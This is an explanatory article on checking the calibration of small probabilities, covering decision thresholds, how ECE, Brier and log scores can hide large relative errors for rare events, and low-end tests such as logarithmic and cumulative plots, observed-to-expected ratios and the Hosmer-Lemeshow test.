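# Calibration at small probabilities: checking, correcting and trusting estimates of rare events

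## What does it mean for a small probability to be well calibrated?

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather service is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which it forecast a 30% chance of rain. The same standard applies to small probabilities, so the event should happen in about one in 1,000 of the cases to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000.

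Small probabilities matter because many important decisions depend on them. A cancer screening programme tests for a disease that most of the people it invites do not have. A safety monitor on an AI service looks for the occasional dangerous request among many harmless ones, and a risk assessment may deal with a failure that nobody has yet seen. The probabilities in these cases are mostly below about 1 in 100.

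### Stated probabilities and observed frequencies

For an event that either happens (Y = 1) or does not (Y = 0), the formal condition is

P(Y = 1 | forecast = p) = p

for every value p that the forecaster uses. Collect all the cases with forecast p, and the share of events among them should equal p. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give this definition in their survey of the theory and explain why anyone needs it. Nobody ever observes the true probability of an event. The data hold only outcomes, rain or no rain, so there is no way to compare forecast and truth case by case. Calibration puts in its place a comparison that data can settle, between a forecast and the average outcome in a group of cases.

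A calibrated probability describes the cases that share a forecast, and it need not be the best possible estimate for any one of them. Two calibrated predictors may therefore give different chances of rain tomorrow, such as 60% and 30%. Gopalan and Hu see no contradiction in this, because the two predictors average over different sets of days. In the same way, two calibrated models could give one patient risks of 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000.

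The reliability diagram is the standard way to show calibration. An analyst sorts the forecasts into bins and plots each bin's observed event frequency (vertical axis) against its average forecast (horizontal axis). If the forecaster is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Events happened more often than forecast in bins above the diagonal and less often in bins below it.

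In *Classifier Calibration*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) draw such a diagram from a table of 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, or 53%, so that point lies above the diagonal. It followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20 and 29%, or 23%, so that point lies slightly below. The lowest of the ten bins, from 0 to 9%, is empty. Even a full bin would reveal little about small probabilities, because it would combine forecasts of 0.1% and 9% into one point. On an ordinary diagram, all probabilities below 1 in 100 fall within a hundredth of the horizontal axis.

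In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) rank four versions of calibration from loosest to strictest. Mean calibration requires the average forecast to match the overall event rate. Weak calibration also requires that the forecasts are not, on the whole, too extreme or too close to the average. Moderate calibration is the condition above, and is what "calibrated" means without qualification. Strong calibration requires forecasts to match the event rate for every combination of patient characteristics, which they regard as utopian.

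### Calibration and discrimination

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Suppose that a disease affects 2 people in 1,000 and a model gives every person a probability of 0.002. The model is perfectly calibrated, because the share of these people who have the disease is also 0.002, but it can't help a screening programme choose whom to examine. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves in general that a predictor is calibrated if it ignores all information and always predicts the base rate (the share of all cases in which the event occurs).

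Such a model lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events than to non-events. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen event has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event. An AUC of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means a perfect ranking.

Real forecasts can be well calibrated but poor at separating days with an event from days without one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared four sets of day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts were well calibrated, with a miscalibration score of 0.007, but were the worst of the four at separating flare days from quiet ones, with a discrimination score of 0.035. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecasts were about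 equally well calibrated, with a miscalibration score of 0.006, and had about twice the discrimination score, at 0.073.

Conversely, a model can rank patients correctly but give them the wrong probabilities. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, imagine dividing by 100 every output of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The order of the patients and the AUC would stay the same, but doctors who followed the new numbers would advise even women at extremely high risk against the more extensive operation.

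A milder form of this has occurred with models in use. The 2019 paper on calibration cites a validation in 2 million British patients of two models for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Their AUCs were almost the same, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated QRISK2-2011 would have selected 110.

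So an evaluation needs to check both properties, and a calibration score by itself can favour the less informative model. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which a predictor that always states 0.5 has an expected calibration error (the average gap between stated and observed frequency) that shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. A forecaster who reports the true, varying probabilities has an error of at least 1/3, because almost no two of those probabilities are equal and each is therefore compared with a single outcome, which is either 0 or 1.

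### The decision threshold

The practical case for calibration comes from decisions. Suppose that someone must choose whether to act on a possible event, for instance by calling a patient back or blocking a request. A false alarm costs C and a missed event costs L, each measured against what the right decision would have cost. If the event has probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. The general rule, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states for any table of costs, is to take the option with the lowest expected cost. Acting is cheaper when pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

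p > C / (C + L).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and going without one in the rain has a loss of 0.9, so it is better to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 0.1. Quintana, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models*, interpret the threshold as an exchange rate between unnecessary and necessary treatments. A doctor who would accept K unnecessary treatments to give one necessary treatment should treat when the risk is above 1/(1 + K). Doctors often use ADNEX with a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that finds a cancer.

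A decision maker who knows nothing about a case except the forecast can apply this rule to a calibrated forecast as if it were the true probability. Simeone shows that no other way of using the forecast does better on average. This guarantee fails without calibration, and when probabilities are small, errors that look tiny can be enough to break it.

For an event so harmful that L = 999C, the threshold is C / (1,000C) = 0.001. Suppose a model gives a group of cases a probability of 0.0005 when the true risk is 0.002. The forecast is below the threshold, so the decision maker does nothing, although the true risk is twice the threshold. In 10,000 such cases there will be about 20 events. Doing nothing costs 20 × 999C = 19,980C, while acting on every case would have cost 9,980C. The cost of doing nothing is therefore about twice that of acting, and four times the 4,995C implied by the model's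 forecast of five events.

The absolute error here is 0.0015, too small to see on a reliability diagram. In the middle of the scale an error of that size hardly matters. The rule p > C/(C + L) is the same as L/C > (1 − p)/p, which makes it possible to work out who would choose wrongly:

| Forecast | True risk | Absolute gap | Cost ratios L/C that lead to the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5015 | 0.0015 | 0.994 to 1 |
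| 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.0015 | 499 to 1,999 |

When p is near zero, (1 − p)/p is almost exactly 1/p. A forecast that is too low by a factor of four therefore has the same effect on the decision as underestimating the harm of a missed event by a factor of four. So small forecasts should be judged by their ratio to the true probability.

The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected to the logarithmic score, a rule for grading forecasts whose penalty grows without limit as the probability given to what happened approaches zero. He found it unacceptable to insist that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously". The Korean flare forecasts illustrate his objection. They were well calibrated by other measures, but their average logarithmic score was infinite because at least one of them gave probability zero to something that then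 occurred.

How accurate a small probability has to be depends on the thresholds at which people act on it. For many users, Selten is right. Someone whose thresholds are all near 0.1 will do nothing at either 0.0005 or 0.002, so confusing the two does them no harm. But someone with a threshold of 0.001 will act at 0.002 and not at 0.0005, so the error changes their decision, regardless of the merits of logarithmic scores.

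*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) considers rescaling a model whose scores rise with the true risk. It shows that, among all rescalings that keep the patients in the same order, one yields the greatest net benefit if and only if it is calibrated at the decision threshold. Net benefit is true positives minus false positives, with the false positives weighted by their relative harm. The paper's example is a 2013 US guideline that recommended statins above a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 7.5%. For that decision, confusing a 30% risk with a 40% risk makes no difference, as long as the model puts patients on the right side of 7.5%.

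### From a flag to a probability

Many tests and monitors only flag a case or let it pass, without giving a probability. Calculating the probability that a flagged case is a true event requires the base rate, π, and two properties of the test. Sensitivity, s, is the share of true events that the test flags. The false positive rate, q, is the share of non-events that it flags.

Of all cases, a share sπ are events with a flag and a share q(1 − π) are non-events with a flag. Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true events, as the first share divided by the sum of the two:

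PPV = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π)).

*Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) repeats an example from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute. A rapid test for the coronavirus has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. If 5 people in 10,000 have the infection, the test flags 4 of them and about 200 of the 9,995 others, so the positive predictive value is 4/204, or 2%. If 1,000 in 10,000 have it, the same test flags 800 infected and 180 uninfected people, and the positive predictive value rises to 81.6%.

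Most people get such problems wrong. Hefter and colleagues gave eight of them to 30 physicians and 56 students, and 65% to 93% of the answers were incorrect, depending on the problem. The physicians did not do significantly better than the students on a measure that combined correctness with confidence.

The odds of an event after a flag equal the odds before it multiplied by s/q, the likelihood ratio. The rapid test has a ratio of 40. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculates that at a base rate of 1% a flag needs a ratio of 99 to be right half the time. At the 0.05% base rate of the German example, it would need 1,999. Pollanen studies the tools that US courts use to predict violent re-arrest before trial. At a base rate of 3%, these tools would need a ratio of about 32 for half their flags to be right, but the published evidence puts their ratios at roughly 2 to 6. With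 a ratio of 6, about 16% of the flagged defendants would be re-arrested for a violent offence. Rescaling the scores cannot help, because it leaves the order of the defendants, and hence the ratio, unchanged.

A flag with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. In the German low-prevalence case, the calibrated probability of infection is about 0.02 after a positive test and about 0.0001 after a negative one. If the threshold for acting is 0.001, a positive result justifies acting and a negative one does not, even though 98% of positives are false. If the threshold is 0.1, even a positive result does not justify acting. Pollanen's benchmark of one half comes from an analogy with a legal standard of proof. It may well suit a decision to detain someone, but there is no particular reason to apply it to a decision to run a cheap second test.

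### What a small probability can refer to

"One in 1,000" can mean rather different things, and frequencies can check some of them much better than others.

Small probabilities are easiest to check when they are scores for each case in a large population, such as a cancer risk for every woman in a screening programme or a danger score for every message sent to a chatbot. The definition of calibration applies directly to these scores, so about 100 of every 100,000 cases with scores close to 0.001 should be events. An analyst with enough recorded outcomes can count them.

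An estimate may concern the failure rate of one system, such as the chance that a certain valve sticks when an operator tries to close it. Frequencies can check this too, if someone can repeat the trial many times under the conditions that matter. But this tests only the estimate for that valve, and is little evidence of whether the method behind it would be right about the next one.

A one-off event, such as an accident at the first plant of a new design during its first year, has no frequency of its own. Whether or not the accident happens, the outcome cannot prove a forecast of 1 in 1,000 right or wrong. Silva Filho and colleagues quote the UK Met Office making the same point about rain. A dry day does not refute a forecast of 80%, and only a long run of days with that forecast can show whether it was any good. For a one-off event, the nearest substitute is the forecaster's record on other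 questions. That record tests the forecaster, and applying it to the new plant assumes that the old questions were similar enough. When the probabilities are small, it also takes many forecasts for the record to become informative. Suppose a forecaster has given 1 in 1,000 to a hundred unrelated events. If the true chance of each was 1 in 200, five times as high, there is still a 61% probability that none happened.

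## Why can a good overall score hide large errors at small probabilities?

Overall scores average the errors of all cases, and most measure each error by its absolute size. A forecast of 0.0001 for a true risk of 0.001 is ten times too low but only 0.0009 away from the truth. Even if a model makes this error in every case, its average error is only 0.0009.

### One example, three scores

Suppose a model estimates the probability of an event in each of a million cases. It gives 0.0001 for 990,000 cases whose true risk is 0.001, and correctly gives 0.2 for the other 10,000. The forecasts for the large group add up to 99 events, but about 990 occur. The small group has about 2,000 events, so about a third of all events occur in cases with a forecast of 0.0001. Anyone whose decision threshold lies between 0.0001 and 0.001 should act on every case in the large group, but will act on none of them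 if they follow the model.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, call the expected calibration error (ECE) the most widely used measure of miscalibration. The usual way to estimate it is to sort the forecasts into bins and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |o_b − f_b|,

where N is the number of cases, n_b the number in bin b, o_b the share of events in that bin and f_b its average forecast. The two groups in the example fall into different bins, so the ECE is 0.99 × 0.0009 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.00089. That looks excellent. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, report an ECE of 0.024 for an image classifier before any correction and 0.007 after one.

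The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, which is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)².

The log score (also called log loss) takes the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened and averages minus its logarithm:

Log = −(1/N) Σ [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)].

Lower is better for both scores. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, but the advantage over stating a wrong one may be too small to notice. The table compares the model with one that states the true risk in every case. The last column shows how far the model would have to overestimate the 0.2 risks, with everything else correct, to worsen the score by the same amount.

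| Score | True risks | Model's forecasts | Change | Equally costly forecast for the 0.2 group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.00089 | +0.00089 | 0.29 |
| Brier | 0.002589 | 0.002590 | +0.03% | 0.21 |
| Log | 0.01283 | 0.01422 | +11% | 0.45 |

An error in a stated probability raises the expected Brier score by the square of the difference between the stated and true probabilities, so an error that is large relative to a small probability barely changes the score. Suppose the true probability is 0.001 in 99% of cases and 0.20 in the remaining 1%. Stating 0.0001 in all of the 99%, a tenfold underestimate, worsens the expected score slightly less than stating 0.21 instead of 0.20 in the 1%.

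### Why the log score reacts more strongly

The difference comes from the 990 events in the large group. Under the Brier score, the penalty for an event with a forecast of 0.0001 is 0.9998, barely more than the 0.9980 it would have been with the correct forecast of 0.001. Under the log score, the penalty is 9.21 instead of 6.91. The lower forecast slightly improves the log score for each non-event, but the 990 extra penalties of 2.3 outweigh that gain.

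More generally, let q be a small true risk and let the forecast be r times as large. The expected penalty for the error is q²(r − 1)² under the Brier score and close to q(r − 1 − ln r) under the log score. If the true risk and the forecast both shrink by a factor of ten, the relative error stays the same, but the log penalty falls by a factor of about ten and the Brier penalty by a factor of a hundred. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a comparison of scores for prediction tournaments, similarly reports that the Brier penalty for a given absolute error is uniform across the scale, while the log penalty is harsh near 0 and 1.

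The Brier score can rank a forecast of zero above a reasonable estimate. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2004) considers an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 and two forecasts, 0 and 1 in 400. The forecast of 0 gets the better Brier score, even though it rules out an event that will happen sooner or later. Jewson concludes that meteorologists should replace the Brier score with one based on the likelihood, such as the log score.

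Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) show more generally, in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, that for any true probability below one half, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. Their example uses a true probability of 0.001, which they chose to be comparable to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck there.

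The log score has the opposite weakness, because a single event with a forecast of zero makes the average infinite, as with the Korean solar flare forecasts. An analyst can replace zeros with a tiny number, but the penalty then depends on that number. The event adds 13.8 to the total if the replacement is one in a million and 34.5 if it is 10⁻¹⁵. Recording errors also distort the score. If someone wrongly records a harmless case with a forecast of 0.0001 as an event, that case adds as much to the total as about 650 average cases in the example.

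Extreme forecasts also make the log score noisier. In the simulations in *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022), the error bars for some methods were much wider under the log score than under the Brier score, mainly because random forests (averages of many decision trees) often gave extreme predictions. The two scores still led to largely the same conclusions about which method was better, so the noise is little reason to avoid the log score, though it is a reason to report the score's uncertainty.

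### Bins that mix different risks

The ECE in the example is small but correct. With other forecasts, binning can hide the error completely. Analysts often use ten bins of equal width, as *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) does in a study of data with few events, so the lowest bin holds every forecast below 0.1.

If the large group stays the same but the 10,000 other cases have a true risk of 0.01 and a forecast of 0.0991, the forecasts imply 99 events in the large group and 991 in the small one, or 1,090 in all. About 990 and 100 actually occur, which also adds up to 1,090. All the forecasts are in the lowest bin, where the average forecast equals the share of events, so the ECE is zero even though every forecast is wrong by a factor of about ten. The Brier score, which uses no bins, worsens by 7%, but almost all of that comes from the overestimates in the small group.

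Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin anywhere on the probability scale. Nixon and colleagues constructed a case with 450 predictions at 52% confidence, all wrong, and 550 at 58%, all right. Both sets fall in the same bin. Its average confidence is 55.3% and its accuracy is 55%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.003.

This mixing is common with rare events because most forecasts are close to zero. In *TCE*, Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023) point out that when one bin holds the great majority of forecasts, the ECE does little more than compare the overall average forecast with the base rate. Their alternative, the test-based calibration error (TCE), is the percentage of forecasts that differ significantly from the event frequency in their bin, according to a statistical test applied to each forecast. The bins are also chosen to suit the data.

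The two measures gave sharply conflicting results for five models trained on a data set about abalone, a kind of shellfish. A random forest had the lowest ECE, 0.0127, but 34% of its forecasts failed the test, compared with 4% for a neural network with an ECE of 0.0167. Van Calster and colleagues warn that in calibration tests generally, a trivial error can be statistically significant if the study is very large, so these percentages also need some caution.

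Bins with equal numbers of cases, which Nixon and colleagues recommend, separate small forecasts better. Newer checks such as the Cutoff Calibration Error examine chosen ranges of forecasts. But better bins alone do not solve the problem of scale, because the absolute difference between two small probabilities is always small. In the original example, ten bins of equal size give an average gap of 0.00089. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests that risk-averse users look at the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which an average can hide. Here the largest gap is 0.0009, almost the same as the average.

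### Scoring only the predicted class

Machine learning researchers often compute the ECE using only the probability of each case's most likely class, as predicted by the model. For a rare event, that class is nearly always "no". In the example, the model's confidence in "no" for the large group would be 99.99%, and "no" would be correct 99.9% of the time. The model would be wrong ten times as often as its confidence implies, but the gap would still be 0.0009, which looks negligible beside an accuracy of 99.9%.

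With more than two classes, the ECE also leaves out every probability except that of the most likely class. Suppose a model divides scans into healthy, infected and cancerous, and "healthy" is the most likely class for every scan. If the cancer probabilities are all ten times too low and the infection probabilities are too high by the same amount, the ECE is the same as if both were correct. Nixon and colleagues criticize the measure for this, noting that a physician may care a great deal about the second or third most likely disease.

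Pooling the classes that the model does predict can also mislead. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) gives the example of a patient whom a model diagnoses with disease D at 60% confidence. The patient wants to know how often the model is right when it diagnoses D at that confidence, but the usual ECE measures only how often it is right when it is 60% confident about any disease. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Nixon and colleagues found that one correction method reduced the ordinary ECE from 0.067 to 0.015 (78%). When they computed the error for each class separately and averaged the results, the same method reduced it only from 0.224 to 0.181 (19%).

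### Scores that shrink with the base rate

A forecaster who always states zero has an ECE equal to the base rate. If events happen in 1 case in 1,000, this forecaster gets an ECE of 0.001 without knowing anything about the subject. A small ECE is therefore evidence of good calibration only if it is small compared with the base rate. In the million-case example, the ECE of 0.00089 is 30% of the base rate of 0.00299, because 891 of the 2,990 events are missing from the forecasts.

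Matsubara and colleagues illustrate the same problem by comparing two forecasts. One is 0.49 when the true frequency is 0.50, an error of 0.01. The other is 0.0001 when the true frequency is 0.01. Its error is slightly smaller, at 0.0099, although the forecast is a hundred times too low.

They also ran a simulation in which they trained one model on data with a base rate of 50% and another on data with a base rate of 1%. They then tested each model on new data, with the same base rate or a different one:

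| Base rate in training | Base rate in the test | ECE | Forecasts that failed the test (TCE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.0138 | 7% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.0963 | 96% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.0017 | 3% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0094 | 96% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0139 | 92% |

Even when the population had no events, the 1% model had a lower ECE than the well-calibrated 50% model. When events were twice as common as it predicted, its ECE was about the same as the 50% model's. Anyone who monitors a system by its ECE could therefore mistake a fall in the base rate for an improvement in calibration.

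The Brier score has the same dependence. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) explains that the score's expected value depends on the true probabilities even when the forecasts are perfect. It is close to 0.25 if all the true probabilities are near one half, and about 0.001 if they are all 0.001. *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers* (2021) gives the example of a dummy model that gets a Brier score of 0.01 by outputting zero for 100 images, one of which shows the disease.

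One common adjustment divides the Brier score by that of a forecaster who always states the base rate, then subtracts the result from 1. This makes scores easier to compare across populations but does not make errors at small probabilities easier to see. In the example, the scaled score is 13.15% with the true risks and 13.12% with the model's forecasts.

Another adjustment, by Wallace and Dahabreh, computes the Brier score separately for events and non-events. According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), they found that models trained on data with few events systematically underestimate the probability of the rare class even when overall calibration looks good. Their split keeps the many non-events from outweighing the few events, but it does not change how the score treats a small probability, and in the example the score for events worsens by only 0.08%. *Reviving Threshold-Moving*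 (2016) also warns that the score for events can make overestimates look like good calibration, because a model that gives everyone a probability of 1 gets a perfect score on the events.

### Measures that use only the order

The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so in the example it is 0.83 with both the true risks and the model's forecasts. Some researchers recommend other measures for rare events, such as the area under the precision-recall curve, which compares positive predictive value with sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues note that this measure also stays the same under any distortion that preserves the order.

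Accuracy, the share of cases that a model classifies correctly, is no better at revealing these errors. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, both sets of forecasts classify every case as a non-event and are right 99.7% of the time. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) surveyed papers from three 2024 conferences with the help of a language model. Even so, accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, where it appeared in more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers. Proper scoring rules were rare.

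### How much should the low end count?

Nixon and colleagues argue that in many applications the rare event, such as an accident or a rare disease, matters most. They say that telling a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.001 is very hard and may matter far more than telling 0.3 from 0.301. They therefore suggest that a measure for such applications should give extra weight to the ends of the scale. They also say that existing measures treat the two differences as equivalent, but the first is nine times as large as the second. The argument works if the second pair is 0.3 and 0.309, because the two differences are then equal.

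Some applications call for leaving the smallest probabilities out of the check. In *Making Heads and Tails of Models with Marginal Calibration for Sparse Tagsets*, Kranzlein, Liu and Schneider (2021) studied two programs that label each word of a text with one of several hundred tags. More than 98% of the programs' scores were below 0.0001. They left out the lowest scores because so many near-zero values would have hidden the errors in the tags that the programs might choose. This is sensible for tagging, where nobody acts on a probability of 0.0001, but in a screening programme it could remove most of the people who go on to develop the disease. Nixon and colleagues themselves propose dropping tiny probabilities when there are many classes, and say that the middle of the scale matters more for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

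Flores and colleagues use an older result to show how the Brier and log scores weight different decision thresholds. Suppose a user with decision threshold c incurs a loss of c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a missed event. The Brier score is then proportional to the user's average loss when every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The log score instead weights each threshold by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 1,000 at a threshold of 0.001 and 4 at 0.5.

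This explains the results for the million cases. The model's error changes decisions only for thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.001. These make up 0.09% of the scale, so they get 0.09% of the weight in the Brier score. In the log score, they get as much weight as all the thresholds between 0.1 and 0.53.

Neither weighting is right for everyone. If the plausible thresholds are known, Flores and colleagues propose averaging the losses over only that range. To do this with the Brier score, an analyst raises every forecast below the range to its lower end, lowers every forecast above it to its upper end, computes the score, and subtracts a term that depends only on the outcomes. Their example is the use of tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer, for which experts have suggested risk thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. Of the four models they compared, one adapted to a threshold of 2% had the worst ordinary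 Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. But over the range of suggested thresholds it had the best score, 18% lower than the rest.

In the million-case example, restricting the thresholds to between 0.0001 and 0.001 raises the loss from using the model instead of the true risks from 0.03% to 81%. But someone must set that range in advance. Jewson's argument for the log score is specifically about users who do not yet know what decisions they will face. For them, a score that still gives weight to very low thresholds is safer, provided that no forecast is exactly zero.

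## How can calibration be checked at the low end, and what have such checks found?

The most direct check is to count the events among the cases with small forecasts. In the example of a million cases, 990,000 have a forecast of 0.0001, so about 99 of them should be events. About 990 are, which means the forecast is about ten times too low. But real forecasts take many values, so an analyst has to decide which cases to count together. Most methods differ mainly in how they group the cases.

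### Logarithmic plots and ratios

On an ordinary reliability diagram, all forecasts below 0.01 are crowded into one corner. Logarithmic axes give the interval from 0.0001 to 0.001 the same length as the interval from 0.1 to 1, so forecasts that are ten times too low lie the same distance above the diagonal anywhere on the scale. The point for the 990,000 cases, which is almost at the origin of an ordinary diagram, lies a factor of ten above the diagonal on logarithmic axes.

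A logarithmic axis has no zero, so a bin without events cannot be plotted at its observed rate. Dropping such bins would make the model seem to underestimate risk, because only the bins that happened to contain events would remain. It is better to plot the upper end of a confidence interval for their event rates.

Using bins with equal numbers of cases spreads the small forecasts across several bins. With ten such bins in the example, nine contain only forecasts of 0.0001, and each has about 100 events where the forecasts imply 10. The tenth combines the remaining 90,000 low forecasts with the 10,000 forecasts of 0.2. It has about 2,090 events against an expected 2,009, so the tenfold error in its low forecasts is barely visible.

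Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, object to bins in general. Wide bins average out the noise but blur differences between forecasts, while narrow bins preserve those differences but leave more noise. The choice of width is fairly arbitrary, so analysts can fudge the result, even unintentionally.

Checking one band of forecasts, such as those between 0.0001 and 0.001, is often enough for a decision. The observed-to-expected ratio for a band is the number of events in it divided by the sum of its forecasts. In the example this is 990/99 = 10. The ratio's precision depends on the number of events, not the number of cases. With 990 events, the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.4 to 10.6, but the same ratio from 10 events and 1 expected would have an interval from 4.8 to 18.4.

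The ratio can still hide errors that cancel. In the version of the example where forecasts of 0.0001 are ten times too low and forecasts of 0.0991 are ten times too high, the ratio is exactly 1 for all forecasts below 0.1 taken together, but 10 for those below 0.001 and 0.1 for those between 0.01 and 0.1. Calculating the ratio separately in bands that each span no more than a factor of ten would have revealed both errors.

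Such checks sometimes find that a model errs in opposite directions at low and high predicted risks. *Risk-based referral model to nephrologist specialist care in Stockholm* tested an equation that predicts kidney failure in patients of whom 1.4% went on to need dialysis or a transplant. The two-year predictions were good on the whole, but slightly too low in the lower-risk groups and too high in the higher-risk ones. The five-year predictions were too low in every group.

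### Cumulative plots

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommend a plot that needs no bins. The analyst sorts the n cases from the lowest forecast to the highest and, for each k, adds up the errors of the first k cases:

C_k = (1/n) Σ_{j ≤ k} (y_j − p_j),

where p_j is the forecast and y_j is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise. The plot shows C_k against k/n, the share of cases so far. The slope between any two points is the average amount by which the event frequency exceeded the forecasts in the cases between them. The plot therefore runs level where the model is calibrated, climbs where it underestimates risk and falls where it overestimates it.

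In the example, the plot climbs steadily to 0.00089 over the first 99% of cases and then runs level, apart from chance variation. The low end is easy to find because it is always on the left. The slope is an absolute error, so readers need to compare it with the forecasts at that point to judge how serious it is. Here the slope is 0.0009, nine times the forecasts of 0.0001.

To summarize the plot in one number, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues subtract its lowest point from its highest, which gives the largest total error over any unbroken range of forecasts. In the example this is 0.00089, which looks as harmless as the ECE did, but it is easy to calculate how large it would be by chance. If the forecasts were right, the number of surplus events would have a standard deviation of √Σp_j(1 − p_j), or 41. The actual surplus is 891 events, or about 22 standard deviations, whereas the range for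 a calibrated model would average 1.6 standard deviations.

In a smaller study, the same error could be missed. With 10,000 cases in the same proportions, the surplus would be about 9 events, or 2.2 standard deviations, because 94% of the chance variation comes from the 100 cases with a forecast of 0.2. Among the other 9,900 cases, the forecasts imply one event but about ten occur, which would be very unlikely by chance. A test of the low end should therefore exclude the higher forecasts.

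### The Hosmer-Lemeshow test

For decades, the usual formal test of calibration has been the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. The analyst sorts the cases by forecast, divides them into groups of equal size (normally ten) and computes

HL = Σ_g (O_g − E_g)² / [E_g(1 − E_g/n_g)],

where group g has n_g cases, O_g events and E_g expected events. If HL is larger than a chi-square distribution makes plausible, the test rejects the hypothesis that the model is calibrated. Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2024), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, repeat two standard criticisms. The result depends on the arbitrary number of groups, and it does not reveal whether the forecasts are too high or too low.

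Another problem with using the test for rare events is that the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation when a group has few expected events. If a group has 0.1 expected events and one occurs, that event adds about 8 to the total. By convention, analysts therefore merge neighbouring groups until each has at least five expected events. In the study of 10,000 cases, nine of the ten groups have 0.1 expected events each, so this rule would merge all ten into one. The test would then compare only the overall totals, which can't show where on the scale the error lies.

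A poorly calibrated model can also pass the test because there are few events. *Development and validation of risk prediction models for multiple cardiovascular diseases* reports the test for models of five conditions. The models for coronary artery disease, type 2 diabetes and deep vein thrombosis failed, with p-values below 0.0001, although the calibration plots looked consistent overall. The model for abdominal aortic aneurysm passed, with a p-value of 0.14, but the study describes it as poorly calibrated and attributes this to the low number of events.

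Sadatsafavi and Petkau propose a two-part test based on the cumulative plot. The first part compares the total number of events with the total expected. The second subtracts from the cumulative error the straight-line drift that a wrong total would produce, then takes the largest remaining deviation. The two parts are statistically independent in large samples, so their p-values are easy to combine. In simulations, the combined test usually detected miscalibration more often than a test of the largest cumulative error alone. However, the average risk in those simulations was about 50%, so they are weak evidence about rare events.

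Sadatsafavi and Petkau suggest that the p-values are accurate enough once Σp_j(1 − p_j) reaches about 30. If all the forecasts are small, this means about 30 expected events. With fewer, an analyst can simulate many sets of outcomes from the forecasts and see how often the test statistic is at least as large as the one from the real outcomes.

### Tests aimed at the extremes of risk

All of these tests cover the whole range of probabilities. Song, Kraft and colleagues (2015), in *Testing calibration of risk models at extremes of disease risk*, designed a test for the two ends of the range, where data are sparse and people are most likely to act on their risk estimates. The test adds up the residuals y − p for only the people whose risk is above a high cut-off, only those whose risk is below a low one, or both groups.

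It is difficult to decide where to put the cut-offs. If researchers tried many and reported the most striking result, they would often wrongly reject a good model. Song and colleagues try many cut-offs and take the largest test statistic, but they compare it with the distribution that this maximum would have if the model were right. To find that distribution, they derived the correlations between the sums for different cut-offs. The US National Cancer Institute's epidemiology division (DCEG) distributes the test as an R package, *CBRM*.

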